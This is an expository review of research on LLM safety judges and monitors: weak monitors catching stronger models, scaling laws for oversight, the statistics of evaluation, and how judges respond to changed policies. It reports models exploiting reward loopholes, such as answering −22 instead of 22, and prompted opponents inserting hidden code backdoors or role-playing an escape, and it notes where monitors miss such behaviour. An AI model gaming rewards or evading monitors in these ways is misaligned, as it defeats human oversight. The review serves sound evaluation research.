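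Before training, the model flagged 57% of the gaming cases and 47% of the honest ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Afterwards it flagged 10% and 1%, and its balanced accuracy was still about 55%. Misses jumped because training taught the model to pass almost every program that wasn't insecure in the way it had learned, not because it destroyed an ability to recognise gaming in code, which the model barely had before.

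The trained monitor could still be more dangerous in practice because its failures are harder to notice. Users will look for another monitor if theirs flags half of all honest work. But when a monitor catches every insecure program and rarely flags a secure one, they may not notice that it also approves nine out of ten shortcuts in code.

### Shortcuts and the size of the monitor

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used monitors of different sizes to study shortcuts. They trained models on mathematics and programming problems, used a program to reward correct answers, and deliberately left loopholes. In some of the mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In others, the program accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The models learned to exploit these loopholes. One reasoned its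 way to 22 but answered −22.

Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, or removed the loophole from the checking program, and labelled a response as cheating if it no longer succeeded, so no person had to decide which responses were honest. They then gave the reasoning and answer from each response to Qwen2.5 monitors with 7B, 14B and 72B parameters, whose task was to judge whether the model had really solved the problem.

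The monitors come from one family and generation, so the comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well. Larger monitors did better on all eight cheating models, but the 72B monitor was only slightly better than the 14B one.

The monitors also did worse when the cheating model was stronger, which Wang and colleagues attribute to stronger models writing better reasoning. In one of their mathematics experiments, the 72B monitor relied mostly on logical errors as signs of cheating, so it was partly detecting bad mathematics. A more capable model makes fewer of these errors.

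Even the larger monitors often did poorly. In experiments with a cheating 3B model, the F1 score of the 72B monitor levelled off near 0.7 in mathematics, and a 32B monitor stayed below 0.1 in programming. The 72B monitor caught cheating when the leaked answer took several steps of arithmetic to work out, because the 3B model had to write those steps down. When the 3B model could simply copy the answer, its output contained much less evidence of cheating.

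This is only a partial test of a weak judge judging a strong model. The cheating models were much smaller than the largest monitor, although one, at 14B parameters, was larger than the 7B monitor. If stronger models are harder to catch even for a monitor several times their size, a monitor weaker than the model it judges will probably have more trouble.

Wang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no judge. They cut off the model's reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. A model that has copied its answer can often give that answer near the start of its reasoning, while an honest one usually needs most of its reasoning first. In the 3B mathematics experiment, this method's F1 score was close to 1. However, it requires many runs of the model and a program that checks its answers, so it suits a developer during training better than an outsider who wants to check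 a finished chatbot.

### How the capability gap affects the odds

In an early study of the problem, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had stronger models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Such work showed that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate, but it covered only a few models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used many more pairings to estimate how the success of oversight depends on the ability of each side.

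They treated oversight as a game between a judge and an opponent, and rated both with Elo, the system chess players use. If the judge's rating in a game is $E_J$ and the opponent's is $E_O$, the judge's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_O - E_J)/400}}.$$

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a judge and another as an opponent in each game. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. A gap of 400 points in general rating means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

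They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once the model plays perfectly. These are their results for the four games, with the judge's estimated chance of success against an opponent 400 points stronger:

| Game | The judge's task | Effect of a more able judge | Effect of a more able opponent | Success at a 400-point gap |
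|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Large | Smaller | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side from the arguments | Clear | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Small | Large | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Clear | Almost none | 9.4% |

The much higher figure for debate is not a better result than the others, because a judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time. All four figures are estimates from fitted lines, not results of games at exactly that gap. They also allow for intermediate steps, where a weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success, so by the same estimates a weak judge working alone would do no better.

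Backdoor Code is the game closest to a safety judge's ordinary work. The opponent had to add a hidden flaw to a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong result on an input the opponent chose. Engels and colleagues removed all comments before the judge read the code. Stronger opponents won more often because they were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. Among working flaws, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the judge.

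This supports the argument that a weaker model can recognise a fault it couldn't have produced. Even the strongest opponents won little more than half their games against the weakest judges, which makes the 10% estimate look pessimistic. But the flaws were simple, and people could often see them at once. Real attacks can spread across several files, which would make them harder for a weak judge to follow.

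The games also show that the effect of a capability gap can depend on which side changes. In Debate and Wargames, the opponent's ability hardly mattered, while a more able judge did clearly better. If real monitoring were like this, a company could upgrade the model being judged and keep the same judge without losing much, but switching to a smaller judge would make monitoring clearly worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a stronger model was harder for the same monitor to catch, a difference that a single figure for the gap can't capture.

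There are reasons not to rely heavily on the games. The opponents misbehaved because they were prompted to, and pretending to escape is very different from escaping. Chatbot Arena ratings also depend partly on the style of answer people like. The results varied with the type of question too, and in debates on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, more able judges did hardly any better.

Newer evidence from real systems suggests that monitoring is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that AISI ran on frontier models before their release. It defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

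This general finding does not come from measuring small judges. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent is typically used to monitor another, which keeps the capability gap small. A small monitor would face the same trend but start with less ability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

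### Measuring a stronger model with a weaker judge

A judge can also help to measure how often a model behaves unsafely. The judge's mistakes distort the measurement, but people can label a small sample of the answers and use it to correct the result. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the judged model, this method can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts the judge provides.

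The correction works as follows. Score each answer 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The judge scores a large number of answers, $N$, and people score a smaller number, $n$, which the judge also scores. Writing $s$ for a human score and $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's, the estimated share of safe answers is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

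The first part is the judge's average score over the large set. The second is the average difference between the human labels and the judge's scores on the small set, which cancels the judge's bias on average. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative, so even with a bad judge the estimate is never worse than one from the human labels alone.

The number of human labels saved depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to $1-\rho^2$ times what it would be without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better with the same data.

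Now let $b$ be the share of answers that are truly safe and $A$ the share on which the judge agrees with people. The theorem states that

$$\text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} \le A \le b, \text{ then } \rho^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

An example shows why. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are safe, and the judge is right about 900. Here $A$ and $b$ are both 0.9. The judge makes 100 mistakes, but these can fall in different places:

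| Judge | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags too much | 100 of 100 | 100 | 556 |
| Errs equally in both directions | 50 of 100 | 50 | 802 |
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

All three judges are 90% accurate, but the last one's verdicts give no information about which answers are unsafe. The first is as useful as a judge with this accuracy can be. It passes 800 answers, all of them safe, so the only uncertainty left is about the 200 it flags, half of which are unsafe.

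Variance measures this uncertainty. For an outcome with probability $p$, it is $p(1-p)$. Without a judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the first judge, it is zero for the 800 passed answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 200 flagged ones, an average of 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 0.09 gives 0.556, so 556 labels with this judge give the same precision as 1,000 without one.

The proof generalises this example. Dorner and colleagues hold $A$ and $b$ fixed and vary the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches. Using calculus, they show that $\rho^2$ is highest when the judge catches either none of them or all of them. If it catches none, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 1/9. If it catches all, there are two possible peaks. One occurs when $A$ is less than $b$ and is at most 1/4. The other occurs as $A$ approaches $b$, where

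$$\rho^2 = \frac{2b-1}{2b} = 1 - \frac{1}{2b}.$$

This is 0.44 when 90% of answers are safe and 0.49 when 99% are. It approaches 1/2 as $b$ approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no scores, human labels on a random sample, and no advance knowledge of the judge's error rates. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helps somewhat, but the same limit applies to the standard correction if the judge's probabilities are no more accurate than the judged model. A better judge can save more labels, perhaps up to three quarters of them if it makes half as many mistakes as the judged model.

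The condition $A \le b$ means something different in a safety test than in a test of knowledge. When a model answers exam questions, $b$ is its accuracy, so the condition describes a judge weaker than the model. In a safety test, $b$ is the share of safe answers, which doesn't measure ability. If a model is safe 99.5% of the time, the limit applies to every judge less than 99.5% accurate, including judges far more capable than the model.

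A small judge can save many labels even when the model it judges is much more capable. Suppose a jailbreak test gets unsafe answers from a very capable model half the time, and a small judge correctly classifies about 90% of both the safe and the unsafe answers. The judge's verdicts then have a correlation of 0.8 with the true labels, which saves 64% of the labels. The rarity of harm can matter more to these savings than the capability gap, and it also fills reviewers' queues with false alarms.

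Savings are often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used various models as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When the judges gave yes-or-no scores, they saved less than half of the labels, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judges gave probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B saved slightly more than half of the labels in judging Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate. It saved less than half in judging the stronger Claude 3.5.

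Without correction, a weak judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right and uses its answers as the key. Models X and Y both get those 80 right, but X gets only five of the other 20 right, while Y gets 15. X shares 15 of the judge's wrong answers and scores 95, while Y shares five and scores 85. On MMLU, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key ranked the ten best models badly out of order, even though 79% of those answers were correct. A safety judge can misrank models in the same way if it compares each answer with the one it would have given.

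A later paper, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), builds the judge's error rates directly into the estimate. In the simplest version of this idea, if the judge flags a share $f$ of answers and has a miss rate $m$ and a false alarm rate $a$, the true share of unsafe answers is

$$\frac{f - a}{1 - m - a}.$$

If a judge with a 30% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate flags 10.6% of answers, the estimated share of harmful answers is 1%. If the false alarm rate is really 9%, the estimate rises to 2.6%. Because such a small error matters this much when harm is rare, a company has to know its judge's error rates very precisely. It can't safely reuse error rates measured on another model because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, a judge's bias can vary greatly from one judged model to the next. Measuring them again for each new model takes more human labels, which the judge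 was supposed to reduce the need for.

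## Applying a safety policy that differs from the judge's training

A judge's error rates depend on the policy as well as on the judged model. A judge may agree with human labels because it follows the policy it was given or because its training already favors the same verdicts. To distinguish between the two, researchers change the policy, keep the judged text the same and see which verdicts change.

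### Two steps in a verdict

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Anissa Alloula and three colleagues split each verdict into two steps. The judge first estimates which category of harm the text belongs to, if any, and how severe it is. It then applies the policy to that estimate. If $x$ is the text, $s$ the policy, $h$ the first step and $g$ the second, then

$$\text{verdict} = g(h(x), s).$$

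The standard policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. A text is unsafe if its severity is high in at least one of these categories. The statement that women have historically been discriminated against falls under violence and hate, but it is neutral information, so its severity is low and the verdict should be "safe".

Either step can fail on its own. A judge may get the first step wrong because of an unfamiliar slang word. It gets the second wrong if it recognises that a text is about self-harm but doesn't apply a rule allowing such texts. Alloula and colleagues expect a different prior to affect each step. The judge's knowledge of words and events probably comes mostly from its general training, and its standard for what is unsafe from later safety training. They expect new information in the prompt to change either prior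 easily if it is weak and hardly at all if it is strong.

They measure the two steps with two flip rates:

$$\text{context-sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i + c_i \mid s) \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

$$\text{steerability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict, $N$ is the number of texts, $c_i$ is a short explanation of something in text $i$, and $s'$ is the new policy. $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise.

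Neither formula checks whether the right verdicts changed. Suppose a judge is right about all 100 texts in a test, and a new policy changes the correct verdict for 15 of them:

| Judge's response to the new policy | Verdicts changed | Accuracy under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the right 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Changes 5 of the right ones | 5 | 90% |
| Ignores the policy | 0 | 85% |
| Changes 15 of the wrong ones | 15 | 70% |

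The first and last judges have the same steerability by this formula, but the last one would have been more accurate if it had kept its original verdicts. In general, a judge that started without errors ends up with an accuracy of $1 - q - r + 2c$, where $q$ is the share of texts whose correct verdict changes, $r$ is the flip rate, and $c$ is the share of texts whose verdict the judge rightly flips. A flip rate therefore means little without the accuracy under the new policy. The flip rate also includes chance variation between runs.

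### How 13 judges handled new information and new rules

Alloula and colleagues tested ten general models and three guard models, from Cohere's 3B-parameter Tiny Aya to Qwen3 235B and closed models such as GPT-5.2. To test context-sensitivity, they used 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which most of the judges could not have seen in training. Adding a short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations did little harm. With relevant explanations, Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a glossary of new terms may be an easy way to keep an older open judge useful.

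Not every judge improved with the explanations, and Qwen3 235B did slightly worse. The explanations also gave no consistent benefit on a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, probably because the judges already understood most of the regional terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often on texts with rare words, and new meanings of common words were harder to teach. For example, no judge changed its verdict on a request containing "Learn Chinese" after reading that the phrase had become an insult for athletes who play badly.

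The researchers tested steerability mainly on the multilingual requests. Annotators had recorded each request's category and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdicts under a new policy without collecting new labels. They first removed the policy, and accuracy changed by no more than about two points. The judges' priors may have matched that policy so well because large developers' policies have a lot in common.

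They then altered the policy in two ways. Policy A made every mention of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. Policy B made any mention of the five categories unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although more than 15% should have changed, and accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

The 15% target is exact only for a judge whose original verdicts were all correct. These judges had an average balanced accuracy of only 67% under the standard policy, so some of the verdicts that were supposed to change were wrong at first and became right under the new policy without changing. But the 5% may include chance variation, which the formula doesn't subtract, so the true response could be even weaker. The prompt also told judges to answer without explaining. Some of them might have adapted better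 if they could have reasoned first, since reasoning helped Qwen3 8B a great deal with Alibaba's new rules for an online shop.

The last policy banned only ball sports. Most judges correctly classified more than 95% of 240 texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. Llama Guard 4 12B and NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron guard did much worse. The researchers then applied the same rule to the multilingual requests. None of these mentions sport, so all of them are "safe" under the rule, including the harmful ones. Most judges still followed the rule, but Tiny Aya and the two Claude models got 15–45% of the requests wrong, and Nemotron also got more than 15% wrong.

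A company may not want full obedience in this last test. A judge that allows a request for child abuse material because the policy mentions only football is following its instructions, but anyone who can tamper with the policy can disable it. Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately made guard models resist changed instructions. That makes sense for a filter with fixed rules, but it is a poor choice for a company that writes its own policy.

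### Renaming the verdicts

A judge may fail to apply a new policy because it misinterprets the text or the rules, or because its prior from training interferes. To separate these explanations, Alloula and colleagues removed the word "unsafe" from the prompt and had judges sort the same texts into categories "1" and "2", defined by the same standards of harm. Judges have not been trained on what belongs in category 1, so their prior should matter less.

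On the multilingual requests, renaming more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed under the altered policies. Under the standard policy, it made little difference to accuracy. The effect on balanced accuracy under the altered policies, averaged over the judges, was less consistent:

| Texts | Policy A, "safe"/"unsafe" | Policy A, "1"/"2" | Policy B, "safe"/"unsafe" | Policy B, "1"/"2" |
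|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual requests with answers | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| New slang, requests | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| New slang, requests with answers | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SORRY-Bench, answers | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

SORRY-Bench is a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and it has its own versions of policies A and B. Renaming helped in eight of the ten comparisons, though often by only two or three points. In another, accuracy on multilingual answers under policy B fell by 19 points, to chance level. A company that looked only at the higher flip rate could have missed this drop and adopted the judge.

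The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their label names. The published "safe"/"unsafe" prompt defines low and high severity for each kind of harm and classes high severity as unsafe. The renamed version specifies for each topic which texts belong in category 1 and which in category 2, then gives a rule for combining the topics. Some of the improvement may come from these clearer instructions. If so, a company could rewrite its policy as direct rules and keep the word "unsafe". Either change needs only a new prompt, unlike methods that reweight the judge's scores, so both are worth trying on a labelled sample.

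### What the 13 judges show about size

Training explains the judges' steerability in the ball-sports results better than size does. The 3B model and two guards of 8B and 12B did badly, but the Claude models had the same trouble, and they are almost certainly far larger than 3B. The third guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was not among the failures, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to read policies.

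Judges that changed more verdicts under policy A also tended to change more under policy B, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently one of the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the least, although both are large closed models.

Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between the judges' steerability and their accuracy. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check, didn't predict the judges' accuracy, while scores on tests of general and multilingual knowledge predicted it somewhat better. However, the study had so few judges that it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With 13 judges, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and the comparison with standard tests left out the three guards, which raises the threshold to about 0.63. On this evidence, neither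 high accuracy nor a high IFEval score is enough reason to expect a judge to follow a new policy.

The set of judges also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size, because it includes no family with several sizes from the same generation. The researchers dropped Llama 3 8B and GPT-5 nano because more than 2% of their verdicts were unreadable. Keeping only the small models that could follow the format may make small judges look better than they are.

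### Strict, lenient and reworded policies

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* seems to contradict these results. Weng, Feng and Xie gave judges records of AI agents' actions and a policy of six rules on topics such as fraud, illegal activity and the sharing of user data. They then either changed the policy from strict to lenient, which should alter some verdicts, or reworded it without changing its meaning, which should alter none.

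The strict version told judges to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. It forbade sharing any user data unless the user had explicitly authorised that exact recipient. The lenient version told judges to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases, and treated sharing data as unsafe only if it caused significant harm or there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised it.

The rewordings switched between active and passive sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three people compared each new version with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and what to do in case of doubt. Every rewording had to pass on all six with all three people before the researchers used it. They also ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the resulting chance variation:

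$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flip rate after rewording} - \text{flip rate on identical prompts}$$

These are the results, in per cent:

| Judge | Identical prompt | All rewordings, excess | Moved exceptions, excess | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
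| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The first four are relatively cheap models of the kind companies use in agent pipelines. None is a small open model as defined here, since DeepSeek's is open but far larger than 70B. GPT-5.6 Sol is a frontier model.

Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 32–71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the verdicts did depend on the policy. But rewordings that kept the policy's meaning also changed some verdicts. Weng and colleagues report that the largest excess from rewording was 9.1%, for DeepSeek when exceptions moved to the front. Their detailed results include a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini when sentences switched between active and passive voice, though Gemini's output was often unreadable.

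In one case, an agent republished health information from a public website. DeepSeek labelled this safe under the original policy and under the passive-voice version. When synonyms replaced some of the policy's words, it labelled the same action unsafe because the agent had not checked the copyright. Irrelevant notes, such as a version number, flipped another 2.5–10.5% of verdicts (uncorrected for chance), mostly to "unsafe".

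Rewording the prompt changed no more of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts than repeating it unchanged did. More capable judges may therefore be less sensitive to wording, but this result comes from one model, and GPT-5.4 mini's 1.1% excess in changed verdicts was not statistically significant either.

Weng and colleagues combine their tests in a Policy Invariance Score:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 5\,[\,0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1 - R) + 0.3\,U\,]\bigr)$$

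Here $\Delta$ is the excess flip rate over all rewordings, with negative values set to 0. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go from "unsafe" to "safe". $U$ is the share of flips caused by policy rewrites that are "unreasonable", meaning the rewrite kept the policy's meaning and the case was clear. A case is clear if its human labels agree under a strict and a lenient standard. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.70, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how one counts its unreadable verdicts.

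The score has some odd properties. GPT-5.6 Sol lost points only because 31% of its flips were unreasonable:

$$1 - 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.31 \approx 0.54.$$

The judge had no excess flips, so chance variation could account for all of its flips. Three of the five kinds of rewritten policy kept the original meaning, and two thirds of the cases with paired labels were clear in the sample design used for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. About 40% of flips would therefore count as unreasonable if they fell at random.

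$R$ measures only the direction of the flips, not whether they were correct. A judge could ignore the records and still get a perfect score by calling everything unsafe under the original and strict policies and everything safe under the lenient one, because none of its flips would be unreasonable.

The ranking also depends on the policy. With a second policy, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and it overtook GPT-5.4 mini, which fell to 0.64. Weng and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge with the policy it will use. The separate error rates are probably more useful for such a test than the combined score.

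### Why the flip rates differ so much

Judges changed 5% of their verdicts in one study and up to 71% in the other. One possible reason is the share of ambiguous cases. Only about 10% of the cases in ASSEBench, the collection of agent records behind the strict-to-lenient test, are ambiguous in the sense that the strict and lenient human labels differ. Weng and colleagues deliberately included more. Their flip rates for the two kinds of case, in per cent, imply that a quarter of the records in this test were ambiguous:

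| Judge | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 50.0 |

If ambiguous cases appeared at their natural rate of 10%, DeepSeek's flip rate would fall only from 70.5% to 69%, and Claude Haiku's would stay at about 32%. Ambiguity therefore explains very little of the difference.

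The large flip rates in the table may not be a success either. If the human labels are right, every ambiguous case should flip and no clear case should. The judges flipped 30–68% of the clear cases, and their rates for ambiguous cases were only 3 to 20 points higher. Each flip on a clear case means one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the average error rate on clear cases is at least half the flip rate, or 15–34%. Some of these flips were justified if the written policies were further apart than the two standards the labellers used, which is possible. Even so, the judges seem to have moved their threshold for nearly all cases, largely regardless of whether the policy change affected them.

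The kind of policy change probably matters more. Strict and lenient policies differ in how much evidence they require. An agent's record often doesn't show whether the user authorised an action. When it doesn't, sharing data is unsafe under the strict policy but safe under the lenient one, and neither verdict conflicts much with the judge's training. Policies A and B in the 13-judge study, by contrast, required judges to approve texts about self-harm, or to condemn a request for help, when their training had already fixed the verdict. This fits Alloula and colleagues' idea that a strong prior is hard to override with a prompt.

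It can't be the whole explanation, because policy B was also a stricter version of the original and the judges still barely reacted. Differences in the texts may explain some of the rest. The 13-judge study used mostly short requests that left little doubt about the facts, while the agent records ran to several hundred words and left judges more to reinterpret. The two studies also used different models. Claude models were among the least responsive in both, which again suggests that the developer's training matters. Testing the same judges on the same texts with both kinds of policy change would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

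### Small judges and unfamiliar rules

Some evidence suggests that larger models are better at setting their priors aside. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes an experiment in which the prompt contained examples with deliberately reversed labels. Large models followed the reversed labels, so their accuracy against the true labels fell far below 50%, while small models largely kept to the labels' usual meanings. The result is only suggestive for today's judges, because these models are several generations old and copying a pattern from examples is easier than applying a written rule.

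Deleting a rule tests more directly whether a judge follows the policy it is given. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took cases that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3 4B switched to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% with reasoning. DynaGuard 8B, a guard model trained on custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise the sort of behaviour that policies forbid, and kept flagging it after the rule was removed. The 64% figure may overstate how well Qwen3 4B follows a changed policy, because without reasoning the model had an F1 of only 27 under the full policy and so flagged few violations to begin with.

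Small open judges are also sensitive to changes that don't affect a policy's meaning. When Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the rules, the average consistency of verdicts was 80% for Qwen3 4B, 89% for the same model with reasoning, and 87% for DynaGuard 8B. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. These figures include chance variation, so they can't be compared directly with the excess flip rates of the hosted models.

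Training can be designed to prevent both problems. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, changed a permission or exception in the policy while keeping the agent's record the same, and also changed the record under the same policy. They shuffled and renamed the rules too, so that a guard could not rely on their order. With this data they trained Qwen3Guard at three sizes, which gives the same-family comparison that the 13-judge study lacks. They tested the guards on new cases of the same kind and on DynaBench, the separate test of custom policies for chatbots:

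| Guard | Accuracy, similar cases | Accuracy, DynaBench | Violations caught, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 59.0% | 51.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 58.9% | 51.9% | 2.3% |
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% | 71.8% | 73.0% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% | 74.9% |

Before this training, doubling the size made no difference, because both guards applied a fixed list of harms and caught almost no violations on DynaBench. After it, size mattered mainly on DynaBench, the less familiar test, where the 4B and 8B models were five points apart. They were level on cases like those in training. The 0.6B model caught many violations on DynaBench only because it flagged most conversations, including about 73% of those that broke no rule.

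Another guard with the same name, described in *AdaGuard* (2026), has 4B parameters. It scored 88.2 on a test with changing policies, just behind the general model Gemma 4 26B at 88.8. This is further evidence that suitable training can make up for a model's small size, although Gemma uses only about 4B parameters per token.

Policies with many interacting rules are still difficult for every judge. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked judges to list all the rules that a conversation broke. When the policies included exceptions and conditions, with about 29 rules each, gpt-oss-safeguard returned exactly the right list only 2% of the time at both 20B and 120B, while GPT-5.5 did so 35% of the time. When the judges saw one rule at a time, along with any exceptions that applied to it, the scores rose to 28% for the 20B model, 42% for the 120B model and 52% for GPT-5.5. The larger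 safeguard model therefore did better than the smaller one only when the rules had been organised beforehand. The drawback is that checking 29 rules separately takes 29 calls to the judge for every conversation.

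## Model size and the different ways of steering a judge

When a judge's prior keeps it from fully following a new written policy, a company can try to change its verdicts by adding criteria or worked examples to the prompt, which takes no special access to the model. It can also try reweighting, where it asks the judge about separate qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and caution, and combines the replies using weights it chooses. This also works with hosted models, because it changes only the calculation done after the judge replies.

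Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the company needs either a copy of them or a provider that sells fine-tuning. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the values the model computes internally as it processes text. To do this, the company has to run the model with its own software, which providers of hosted models don't normally allow. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use all of these methods.

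### Separate qualities and their weights

*JudgeProfile*, which researchers at Meta and three universities published in September 2026, uses the same data to compare putting criteria in the prompt, reweighting and fine-tuning. It splits a judge's choice between two answers into perception (identifying which answer is clearer or more detailed) and prioritisation (deciding how much each quality counts).

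The researchers had 21 judges, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose an overall winner and also said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes. The judges compared every attribute twice, with the answers in both orders, and a comparison counted only if the result stayed the same. A logistic model then connects the attributes to the overall choice:

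$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $d_k$ is +1 if the judge found more of attribute $k$ in answer A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent result. The weight $w_k$ is the importance of that attribute, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1.2 and conciseness 0.5, and the judge rates A as more accurate but B as more concise. With $b$ at zero, $z$ is 0.7 and A's predicted chance of winning is 67%. Swapping the two weights lowers that chance to 33%, even though the judge's comparisons haven't changed.

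Weights fitted to a judge's own choices predict about 82% of them. Reweighting instead fits the weights to reference labels, most of them human preferences, and leaves the judge's attribute comparisons unchanged. On held-out test pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

One dataset inflates this gain. In the pairs from RM-Bench, the preferred answer was always plain and the rejected one always elaborately formatted, so style alone was enough to identify the preferred answer, and agreement rose from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 4.0 points instead of 5.5. On JudgeBench, where many labels depend on which answer is correct, reweighting lowered agreement by 2.4 points on average, and Qwen3.5 9B's agreement fell from 80.5% to 64.3%. Reweighting could also lower a safety judge's agreement on harms that depend on a technical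 fact, such as whether a recipe for a poison would work.

The task was always preference, not safety, but the attribute comparisons give a hint about safety. When two judges chose opposite winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, compared with 64.2% for factual accuracy. Disagreements about safety may therefore come more from how judges weigh harm than from some judges failing to notice it. This evidence is weak because the figures exclude every comparison in which either judge gave no consistent result, and most comparisons were excluded. When the researchers counted "no consistent result" as a third reply, judges agreed less about attributes than about the overall winner.

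Reweighting also takes a lot of compute, since 87 attributes in two orders require 174 calls per pair. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights works nearly as well. For Qwen3.5 4B, this gave 4.8 points of the full 5.7-point gain with 12 calls per pair.

### Whether small judges are easier to steer

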